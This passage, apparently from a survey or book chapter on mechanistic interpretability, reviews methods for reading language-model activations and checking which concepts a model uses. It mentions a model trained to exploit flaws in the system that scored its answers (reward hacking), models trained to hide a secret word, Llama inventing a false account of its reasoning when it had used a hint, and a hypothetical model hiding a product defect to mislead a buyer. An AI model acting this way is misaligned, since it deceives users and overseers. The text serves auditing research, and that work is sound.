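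The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. A language model separately described each concept, as is usual for autoencoder features.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, has no such bottleneck. Its decoder can use everything in the activations, but nobody can trace its answers to a short list of concepts. Its original training questions were about instructions given to the model, for instance to talk like a pirate. Huang and colleagues trained a LatentQA decoder on their own data for comparison. On questions about users' age and gender, which neither system had seen in training, the system with the bottleneck did nearly as well as LatentQA once its encoder had trained on 36 million tokens.

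The bottleneck mattered more in a test with secret hints. Llama could name the 9,950th prime number and the ones just after it only when the prompt included a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. The researchers asked each decoder whether the assistant was using any shortcuts. A version of their system without the bottleneck revealed the hint most often, and LatentQA did so almost as often. The 16-concept version did worse, revealing the hint only after the longest training they tried in this test. When they asked Llama itself, it tended to make up a clever trick.

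Llama's failure without the hint shows that it used the hint. The decoders' answers add little evidence, because Llama saw and used a hint in every trial. A decoder that only detected the words "top-secret shortcut" would have scored just as well.

In another test, the researchers added concepts to Llama's activations while it read the message "Hi." For each of 58 concepts, they took Llama's activations on a paragraph about the concept, subtracted those on an unrelated paragraph, and added the difference. Their decoder named the concept far more often than LatentQA or Llama did. But an ordinary sparse autoencoder surfaced more relevant concepts than their encoder did, though both nearly always listed a related concept among their top 16. An auditor who wants candidate concepts to test rather than answers to questions may be better off with the autoencoder.

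### Two explanations of Llama's behaviour

The decoder receives only 16 concepts per token, so when it gives a surprising answer, we can look up which concepts it received. Huang and colleagues did this for two kinds of behaviour.

The first was refusal. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the time the answer mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the encoder's top concepts had a description covering legal contexts and responsibility.

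Huang and colleagues regard the match as independent evidence because the description came from a separate process. The match makes it less likely that the decoder invented the legal theme. But the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests. A request for bomb-making instructions also raises legal issues regardless of why the model refuses. Nobody changed the concept to see whether Llama would still refuse, so the evidence supports at most the claim that the concept was present.

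In the second behaviour, an arithmetic mistake, Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder about the model's non-numerical concepts, it mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and date concepts were among the encoder's top concepts in over 90 per cent of cases. Meng and others had already found in 2024 that date-related neurons contributed to these errors and that suppressing those neurons corrected them. Without that finding, the decoder and encoder results would be no better than the legal evidence, because 9.11 looks like a date.

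This is much stronger evidence of use because it comes from changing the model. The explanation also predicts the particular mistake, since 11 September comes after 9 September. But the comparison has only two possible answers, so we would want to check whether suppressing unrelated neurons also flips the answer. Meng and others intervened on neurons rather than on the encoder's concepts, so their result supports the claim that Llama used information about dates, but not that it used that information in the form the encoder found.

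### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a LatentQA system trained on a wider range of tasks, so that it can answer questions unlike those in its training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

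The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation v. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add v to the oracle's own activation h at that token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer v came from.

The oracles were tested on 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained by other researchers to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. The word was not in the text, and the oracle had no other way to learn it, so these answers must have come from the activations.

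Oracles also give made-up answers, or answers too vague to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of this to LatentQA's training questions, whose answers often can't be recovered from the activations, so training on them rewards guessing. They replaced these questions with ones about how a model's written reasoning would continue, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. This and several smaller changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

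Asking the same question repeatedly also helps identify which answers are likely to be right. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 47 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94 per cent were right, but these covered only 19 per cent of the cases.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs none. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbaliser V, which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, together with a reconstructor R, which turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

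‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first trained them on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation, because without this step the verbaliser produced nonsense. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

NLAs can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

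A description can be false even when the activation is reconstructed well from it. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "ant" for every spider and "spider" for every ant, and the reconstructor learned to reverse the exchange. The reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. Starting training from accurate summaries makes such an exchange unlikely, but the training objective doesn't prevent it.

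The NLA's errors are mostly in the details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Removing a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular claim is true. We can check claims about the text by reading it, but we can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, and those are the ones an auditor cares about.

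The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs trained, but it rose during training in NLAs for three families of open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) curbed this rise by training the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction.

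### Editing a description

A description of an activation can be true even if later layers don't use what it describes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not it describes the later computation. To test whether later layers use what a description mentions, we have to change something, and an NLA lets us specify the change in words.

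Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote a description and computed

d = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added a multiple of d to the model's activation. They tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". With a strong enough edit, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

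Since the new description contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random edit. The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so the model must have worked out the consequence of a penalty.

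This is good evidence that the model's belief about the reward can affect its choice. It is weaker evidence that the belief affected the choice in the unedited run, because the researchers chose the size of the edit, as with the double-strength swaps described earlier. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

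### Whether the description comes from the activation

A describer given the activation at "webs" might write "spider" because the model had inferred a spider. Or it might recover the words "animal that spins webs" from the activation and solve the riddle itself, as an unlimited probe could. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) devised controls for this second possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They define privileged information as information that we can get from a model's internal state but not from its input or by prompting it.

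Their simplest control gives the describer the text instead of the activations. They compared the two on six sets of factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama, LatentQA's method and the text alone both averaged 64 per cent. With Ministral, another open model, the text alone averaged 68 per cent and LatentQA's method 61. Good scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a describer reads what the model has worked out.

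They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from activations, then had a language model answer from the reconstructed text. This matched LatentQA's method on most of the six sets, so the activations contained enough of the input's wording for a describer to succeed without learning anything else about the model.

A stricter test used a model trained on facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food. The describer wasn't trained on those facts. The prompts gave only a person's name. The table averages the results for Llama over six kinds of fact.

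| Facts the model had learned | Right answers from activations, LatentQA's method (%) | Right answers from text alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for someone with that name | 33 | 15 |
| The same facts, shuffled among the people | 4 | 1 |
| Made-up countries, foods and so on | 0 | 0 |

The describer did well only when it could infer the answer from the name. When it read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, it relied on what it had already learned itself, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

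Li and colleagues then tested the reverse case by teaching the describer made-up facts that the model had never seen. A faithful describer should have found none of these facts in the model's activations, but LatentQA's method gave answers that matched them 12 to 45 per cent of the time. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of the matches were probably lucky guesses, though the higher figures are harder to explain by guessing.

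Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 per cent. These results, like the secret-word results, show that a describer can obtain some privileged information, but most of the answers were still wrong. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations, since Li and colleagues had got only 25 per cent from linear probes on related data.

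One of the most impressive results for NLAs is harder to interpret because the describer may have drawn on its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could discover this without access to the training data. But Fraser-Taliente's team had built the NLA from the altered model, so, as they acknowledge, its weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. This makes the descriptions weaker evidence that the concept was present on a particular input, though it is no disadvantage for finding out what a model has encoded.

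In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The text did contain the information, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Qwen's activations contained more of this information than it could state when it read the text.

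They also built the hint test that the prime-number experiment lacked. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, and then one with the mark beside a wrong option. In half the test cases, Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark. In the other half, it gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. A judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark had changed the answer. Every prompt contained the misleading mark, so detecting it did not help the judge decide.

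Scores on this test improved only in the first 100 of 500 training rounds, and none of the changes that improved the NLA on other tasks raised them. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 result by Adam Karvonen and others, in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

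That would fit the earlier two-number example, where the activation contained no information about the weights that later layers gave to the animal and the language. A describer that starts as a copy of the model contains those later layers, but NLA training rewards it only for describing the activation, not for predicting how those layers would use it.

### A model's reports about itself

The auditor could also ask the model whether it meant to mislead the buyer, but she has nothing to check the answer against. Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can write plausible accounts of their own that aren't based on their internal state.

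Concept injection provides the missing ground truth because researchers know which concept they added. They add the vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and prompt the model to report what it detects. They then compare the answer with one from an identical run without the vector. If the model mentions bread only in the run with the vector, the injection caused the report. The experiment with the planted "lightning" used this method.

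*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether a model can detect a concept vector injected into its activations. The model must report an injected thought before it names the concept. Naming the concept isn't enough, because a strong enough vector can make a model say almost anything, and a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own output. With 50 random words, and the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

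In some failures, the injected concept affected the model's words even though the model did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model wrote that it noticed nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey tested reports of intention by putting the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as an honest report should, but the claim of intention was false because the model hadn't written the word.

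In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through what attention carried forward from that exchange. When they asked only whether someone had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent with an injection and 0.2 per cent without. When the prompt also explained how a model might detect an injected concept, the probabilities were 39.9 and 0.8 per cent.

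They also tested whether the model could pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information. The best of 24 prompts recovered 1.66 bits, slightly more than it takes to narrow nine options down to three. The model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

That best figure comes from a logit-lens reading at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's answers. Signs of the injection were strongest around that layer and faded in the last few, so a model can have information about its state that doesn't appear in its answer. Some of the effect may not be introspection. Injections had almost no effect on plain factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, they shifted these answers more than answers about the injection.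 The helpful explanation had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, cutting its accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

Researchers planted the concepts in all these experiments, and a model may be better or worse at detecting concepts that arise without intervention. The results still suggest how much weight the auditor should give to a denial. Suppose she thinks "misleading the buyer" was equally likely to be present or absent, and that the model would report it 20 per cent of the time if present and never if absent. A denial should then lower her estimate that it was present only from 50 to 44 per cent. An admission would be far more informative, but she would still have to remove the concept to find out whether it caused the model to leave out the defect.

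## Checking a whole list of active concepts

Suppose the auditor in the supplier case has tested many concepts separately and kept those that passed, including "defect", "buyer" and "delivery date". The list may still omit a concept that the model relied on, because another concept compensated for it during the test. Even if every concept on the list belongs there, together they may leave much of the recommendation unexplained.

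### Three criteria for a set

Researchers first faced this problem with circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses in the names task described earlier, where the right last word is "Mary", not "John". They proposed three criteria for judging the set they found, and the same criteria work for concepts.

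Let M be the set of all concepts present on an input, and let C be the auditor's list. Let F(K) be the model's output when the auditor keeps the values of the concepts in K and ablates all the others. C∖K is the list C without the concepts in K.

- Faithfulness: the listed concepts are enough to reproduce the output, so F(C) ≈ F(M).
- Completeness: the match survives when we remove any group K of listed concepts from both sides, so F(C∖K) ≈ F(M∖K) for every such K.
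- Minimality: for each listed concept c, there is some group K of other listed concepts (possibly none) such that, once K is gone, removing c as well changes the output substantially.

Completeness differs from faithfulness when either of two concepts is enough to produce the answer. Let the output be 1 if the model answers 8 on the spider prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Let A be the inferred concept of a spider and B a memory of the quiz question. Suppose the output is 1 with A alone, B alone or both, and 0 with neither.

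Removing either A or B alone leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tests one concept at a time finds no active concepts. That empty list fails faithfulness because it gives F = 0, while the full model gives 1. The list {A} is faithful because it also gives 1, but it isn't complete. Removing A from the list lowers its output to 0, while removing A from the model leaves the output at 1 because B is still there. The list {A, B} meets all three criteria. A belongs on it because removing A changes the output once B is gone.

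The supplier case could easily have this form. The model might have left out the defect both to mislead the buyer and to keep the recommendation under a word limit, and either reason alone would have been enough. An auditor who removed "misleading the buyer" would see that the recommendation still omits the defect and would wrongly clear the model.

Fully checking completeness takes a lot of computation because a list of just 25 concepts has about 34 million groups. Researchers therefore have to sample the groups or search for the ones most likely to expose a fault.

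### When either concept is enough

Removing A and B together changes the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the pair matters. Removing A, B and "cello" has the same effect, so a joint test should identify the smallest group whose removal has this effect, here {A, B}. The test doesn't settle whether to call A active, B active, or only the pair active.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, lightning strikes a forest just as someone drops a lit match, and either alone would have started the fire. The 2005 version of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation lets us test A with B switched off. The output then depends on A, so A is a cause, and B is a cause by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 revision lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. B was on, so switching off A alone changes nothing. Under this version, neither is a cause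 alone, but the pair is a cause and each is part of it.

An auditor would write nearly the same report for either version, listing both concepts and noting that either one was enough.

A harder case produces the same four outputs. Suppose B takes over only when A disappears, like the components that compensate after an ablation. If we hold B at its original contribution, as we would with those components, removing A makes the output fall to 0, so only A was active. The same conclusion follows from Halpern and Pearl's theory. Turning whole concepts on and off can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in a quantity inside the run.

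### Interactions between words

All of this assumes that the auditor has candidate concepts to switch on and off. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, avoid that requirement by switching words of the input on and off instead. Let v(T) be the output when the model sees only the words in T and placeholders hide the rest. The interaction of a set of words S is

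I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where |S| is the number of words in S. For a single word this is the output with that word alone minus the output with everything hidden. For two words a and b it is

I({a, b}) = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅)

which is whatever the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members.

Suppose either adjective in the review "This movie is boring and disappointing" is enough to make a network call it negative. Then v is 0 with neither adjective and 1 with one or both. The interactions are 1 for "boring", 1 for "disappointing" and −1 for the pair, which corrects for counting the same effect twice. If both words were necessary, as with "green" and "hand" in "he is a green hand", meaning a beginner, the interactions would be 0, 0 and 1. The pair's interaction is therefore negative when the two words duplicate each other and positive when they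 work only together. Removing one word at a time would show no effect in the first sentence and an effect for each word in the second.

Ren and colleagues prove that the interactions inside any set of visible words add up to the model's output on those words:

v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of I(T)

In the film review, the numbers add up to the right output whether both adjectives are visible (1 + 1 − 1) or only one is (1). The same set of numbers therefore reproduces the output for every way of hiding words, which seems like the ideal explanation.

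The theorem is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would hold equally well for a network with random weights. A sentence of ten words has 1,024 masked versions and 1,024 possible interactions, so the formula turns one list of 1,024 numbers into another. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledge that an interaction may be "just a mathematical transformation" and not something the network has learned.

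Researchers have found that only a few interactions are large, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the output of most networks. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove that the number of large interactions must be small under three conditions: no interaction involves more than a certain number of words, the average output rises as more of the input becomes visible, and hiding part of the input doesn't reduce that average too sharply. They checked the first condition in three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and found that interactions among many words were usually close to zero.

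Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, applied the method to OPT-1.3B, a small open language model. The output was the log-odds of the next word, log(p / (1 − p)). These were the largest interactions they reported for two texts:

| Text (shortened) | Next word | Largest interactions |
|---|---|---|
| "… as described by Newton's laws of" | motion | "laws" 5.99; "Newton's" 3.73; "Newton's" with "laws" 1.10 |
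| "Physicist Isaac Newton was born in the village of" | Newton | "Newton" 6.26; "village" with "of" 1.57; "Physicist" 1.29 |

The second answer is wrong, since Newton was born in Woolsthorpe-by-Colsterworth. The interactions suggest that the model mostly repeated a name it had just read, which is a useful diagnosis that didn't require anyone to guess the cause in advance.

### What the word groups leave out

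The formula's value of 6.26 for "Newton" compares an input consisting of the word "Newton" among padding tokens with one consisting of padding tokens alone. The odds of "Newton" coming next are about 500 times higher in the first. Neither input resembles anything people write, so we may learn little from the model's responses to them about how it handles the full sentence.

Ren and colleagues report that the number of large interactions also depends partly on the placeholders, the values that stand in for hidden words. They developed a way to learn placeholders that make the list of large interactions shorter, so the length of such a list depends on the placeholders as well as the network.

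Replacing words with other words keeps the text natural. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model's failure rate fell almost to zero after researchers replaced four words with synonyms. Such results are easier to interpret than results from padding, but they cover only the few substitutions that researchers tried.

The list may not be unique either. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, add a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when any word in a group is visible. The film review then needs one entry, "boring or disappointing", instead of the three that the original method needs. Both versions reproduce every output. When Chen and colleagues extracted the 100 largest interactions from BERT twice, changing only the starting point of the search, the two lists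 shared 21 per cent of their entries.

One proposed remedy is to keep only the interactions shared by several networks trained for the same task. These probably depend less on chance in the search. But an auditor often looks for what is unique to one model, such as a tendency to hide defects, and this filter would discard it.

Li and Zhang tested whether the interactions behave like learned patterns. They found about 20 to 80 large interactions per input. Two networks trained for the same task shared half or more of the large interactions, and up to 95 per cent of the very largest, compared with less than 5 per cent for randomly chosen sets. The same interaction usually pushed different inputs of one category in the same direction. In networks trained on wrong labels, the interactions carried over to other inputs less well. These results make it unlikely that the large interactions are only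 an artefact of the formula, but the tests used networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, not language models.

Language models seem to have many interactions that explain little. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the interactions in several open models during fine-tuning (further training on examples of a specific task). Most of the interactions that disappeared early involved many words and rarely occurred in other models. About half raised the score of the target words and half lowered it, so they largely cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues regard them as noise. A list that included them could still be perfectly faithful, and requiring the list to be minimal wouldn't remove them, because each has an effect once its opposite is gone.

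The most important limitation, which is unrelated to noise, is that word interactions only show which parts of the input an answer depends on. On the spider prompt, the method could find that "spins" and "webs" together raise the score of "8". It would find this both in the model that infers a spider and in the one that memorised the sentence, because both depend on those words. "Spider" can't appear on the list because it isn't in the prompt. To find the concepts a model uses between the input and the answer, we have to look inside the model.

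### Listing the weights an input needs

Parameter decomposition lists parts of the model's weights instead of parts of its input. The weights are the same on every prompt, but the model may not use all of them on a given prompt. For example, if part of a weight matrix responds only to a direction in which the current activation has no component, that part does nothing on this prompt.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple ones, plus a small remainder:

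W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent that reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The next step is to decide which subcomponents the model needs for a given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method, calls a subcomponent unimportant on an input if we can ablate it by any amount without changing the output. The output must also stay the same whether we ablate all the unimportant subcomponents, only some of them, or each of them partly.

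To apply the rule, Bushnaq and colleagues train a separate network that gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. They then run the model with the weights

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + m₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each m can take any value from that subcomponent's g up to 1. A subcomponent of importance 1 always stays whole, and one of importance 0 can have any strength. Training lowers the importances as far as possible while keeping the output close to the original. It tries random values of m, and also values that a search has picked to do as much damage as it can.

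The any-combination rule matters when two subcomponents cancel. Suppose one adds 2 to the lead of "8" over "6" and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the lead unchanged, so a researcher who ablated everything outside her list at once could omit both from the list without noticing. Removing only one changes the lead by 2, so both are important under the rule.

The rule still doesn't solve the problem of two sufficient concepts. Suppose again that either A or B is enough for the answer. If we mark A as important and B as unimportant, A always stays in place, and we can ablate B by any amount without changing the output. The list {A} therefore passes, and so does {B} by the same reasoning. Because the penalty on importance discourages listing both, a decomposition could record one with no sign of the other. Completeness would reveal the omission, because it also requires us to remove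 the concepts on the list.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed it into subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the dataset, and an average token needed 205 of them, or about 2 per cent.

Those 205 don't reproduce the model exactly. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the loss in predicting the next token rose from 2.71 to 2.94, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by about a fifth. The original model had reached the same loss after about 12 per cent of its training. The any-combination rule also held only approximately. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure, where 0 means no difference. After 160 steps the difference was 25. The decomposition's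 list of unneeded parts is therefore reliable only under fairly mild tests, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible search.

They use "active" in two senses that closely match the distinction between present and used. A subcomponent's activation measures how strongly the current vector drives it, while its importance measures whether the model's output depends on it. Activation can be high while importance is low, because later parts of the model may suppress the subcomponent's effect.

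A count of 205 subcomponents doesn't tell us how many concepts the model used, because a subcomponent is a piece of machinery, not a concept. People still have to work out what each one does from the inputs on which the model needs it. Some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation pointed along the direction v or against it. Other jobs took several subcomponents. For example, two in the attention block of one layer together detect the word "it" with a form of "to be".

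### When several features make one concept

The same difficulty affects any list of dictionary features. A model may represent China with one feature in layer 3, another in layer 4 and so on through the network. A list that counted each feature separately would be long but uninformative, and removing any one feature might have little effect because the others remain.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group features by when they fire. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a sparse autoencoder for every layer, and proceeded as follows:

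1. Run a prompt, such as one asking for the capital of China, and keep the five strongest features of each layer at each token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their values rise and fall together across the prompt's tokens, with a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop features that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in ordinary text.
4. Treat each connected group that remains as a candidate unit.

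Only a few groups had much effect on any answer. Before any edit, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. When the researchers ablated the group for China, the top answers were still capitals, but of other countries: Madrid (39 per cent), Warsaw (10) and Rome (9.5). When they ablated the group for capital cities, "The" became the most likely word, followed by "China" and "Beijing". We would expect both results if each group carried information about its own concept and not the other.

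The researchers then combined ablation with amplification. Ablating "China" and amplifying "Nigeria" should make the model answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. They could also change the relation, for instance from capital to language, or change both the country and the relation. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the predicted answer.

| Task | Change the concept (%) | Change the relation (%) | Change both (%) |
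|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about ten countries | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translating eleven words | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Transforming eight verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 |

Using only the most influential feature of each group, instead of the whole group, lowered success on the country task to 83, 83 and 75 per cent. Groups therefore worked better than single features here, but one feature from each group produced most of the effect.

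The ablation results are better evidence that the model was using "China" on the original prompt than the amplification results are. But the ablations removed more than "China", because the researchers replaced each layer's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which leaves out the error term.

The grouping was also only partly automatic. The program found the groups, but people decided which groups stood for which concepts, and they merged several groups for verbs and translations. Feature descriptions were little help. For example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

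High correlation is also a weak reason to call two features one concept. If a prompt about China's capital contains the word "China" once, a feature for China and a feature for Asia could both fire only on that word and be perfectly correlated. Deng and colleagues found more persuasive evidence by comparing prompts: the main group for China was identical whether the question was about the capital or the currency.

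Correlation can suggest which features belong together, but a better test is whether the model ever uses one without the other. Suppose features for "spider" and "arachnid" always fire together on the spider prompt. On a prompt about a scorpion, only "arachnid" should fire. If the model uses that feature alone to answer a question, the two features represent separate concepts that happened to coincide on the spider prompt. If the features fire together on every prompt, and swapping either produces part of the same change in the answer, there is no reason to count them as two concepts. The number of concepts on a list therefore depends on inputs other than the one under study.

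A list of such groups can't be faithful by itself. Deng and colleagues dropped the features that fire often, and ablating those features in early experiments made the model's output incoherent. The model relies on them for nearly every prompt, even if no one would mention them when explaining why it output "Beijing".

### Tests where the answer is known

For an ordinary model, nobody has the true list to compare with. Researchers can create one by starting from a computation they have specified themselves. Ren and colleagues did this for word interactions in the 2021 study. One of their test functions was

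y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆

where each x is 1 if that input is visible and 0 if it isn't. The correct list has three entries: {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}. They scored each method by its overlap with the correct list, meaning the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either. Their method scored 1.00 on a set of such functions, compared with 0.61 for the Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory.

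A perfect score was guaranteed here because the interaction formula recovers the terms of any function of this form. A more informative test used two networks trained to imitate functions with known patterns, and the overlaps were 0.97 and 0.98. But a network can learn to produce the right outputs in a different way. It might compute x₃(x₁ + x₄x₅) + x₄x₆, which equals the original function and has the same interactions, but uses a sum that the original doesn't contain. So the score shows that the method describes the network's outputs correctly, not that the network computes them from those three patterns.

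Methods that look inside a model need to be tested on models whose internal steps are known. Bushnaq and colleagues note that parameter decomposition has recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including mechanisms that share neurons or work on representations in superposition.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on larger language models. One part tests how well the methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they locate a given variable inside the model. In the second part, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. This result is a reason not to treat a list of firing features as a list of the variables a model uses. However, distributed alignment search ranked higher partly because it trains on examples of the variable it has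 to find, while an autoencoder doesn't.

### Training a network to use its listed concepts

We could also avoid the search by building a network that has to compute its answer from a given list of concepts. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained network and add two parts. An encoder turns the frozen network's last internal layer into one vector per concept, each with a human label such as "climb" or "dive". A vector's length indicates whether its concept is present, and its direction can express details. A new output layer then computes the answer from these vectors alone.

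Besides accuracy, the training rewards three properties:

- Necessity: if the label marks a concept as absent, replacing its vector with one that represents the concept as present shouldn't change the output.
- Sufficiency: the separate contributions of the concepts marked as present should add up to the right output.
- Independence: the contributions of all the concepts should add up to their combined effect.

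"Necessity" here means that absent concepts have no influence. The word usually means that the output would change without the present concepts, and an optional fourth term addresses this by adding credit for each present concept that contributes at least an equal share.

Rountree and colleagues tested the method on flying one aircraft behind another, driving a simulated car, and identifying birds. They estimated how much of the effect on the output came from concepts labeled as present.

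| Task | With the three properties trained (%) | Same design without them (%) | Earlier concept-based method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| Driving | 89.8 | 87.5 | 33.1 |
| Birds | not tested | 91.3 | 41.6 |

The earlier methods recognised the concepts with at least 90 per cent accuracy, but much of their output came from absent concepts. On the aircraft task, two of the four concepts are present at any time, so we would expect 50 per cent of the output to come from absent concepts if the labels had no bearing on which vectors mattered. Here too, the concepts present differed from the concepts used, even though researchers had designed these networks to be self-explaining.

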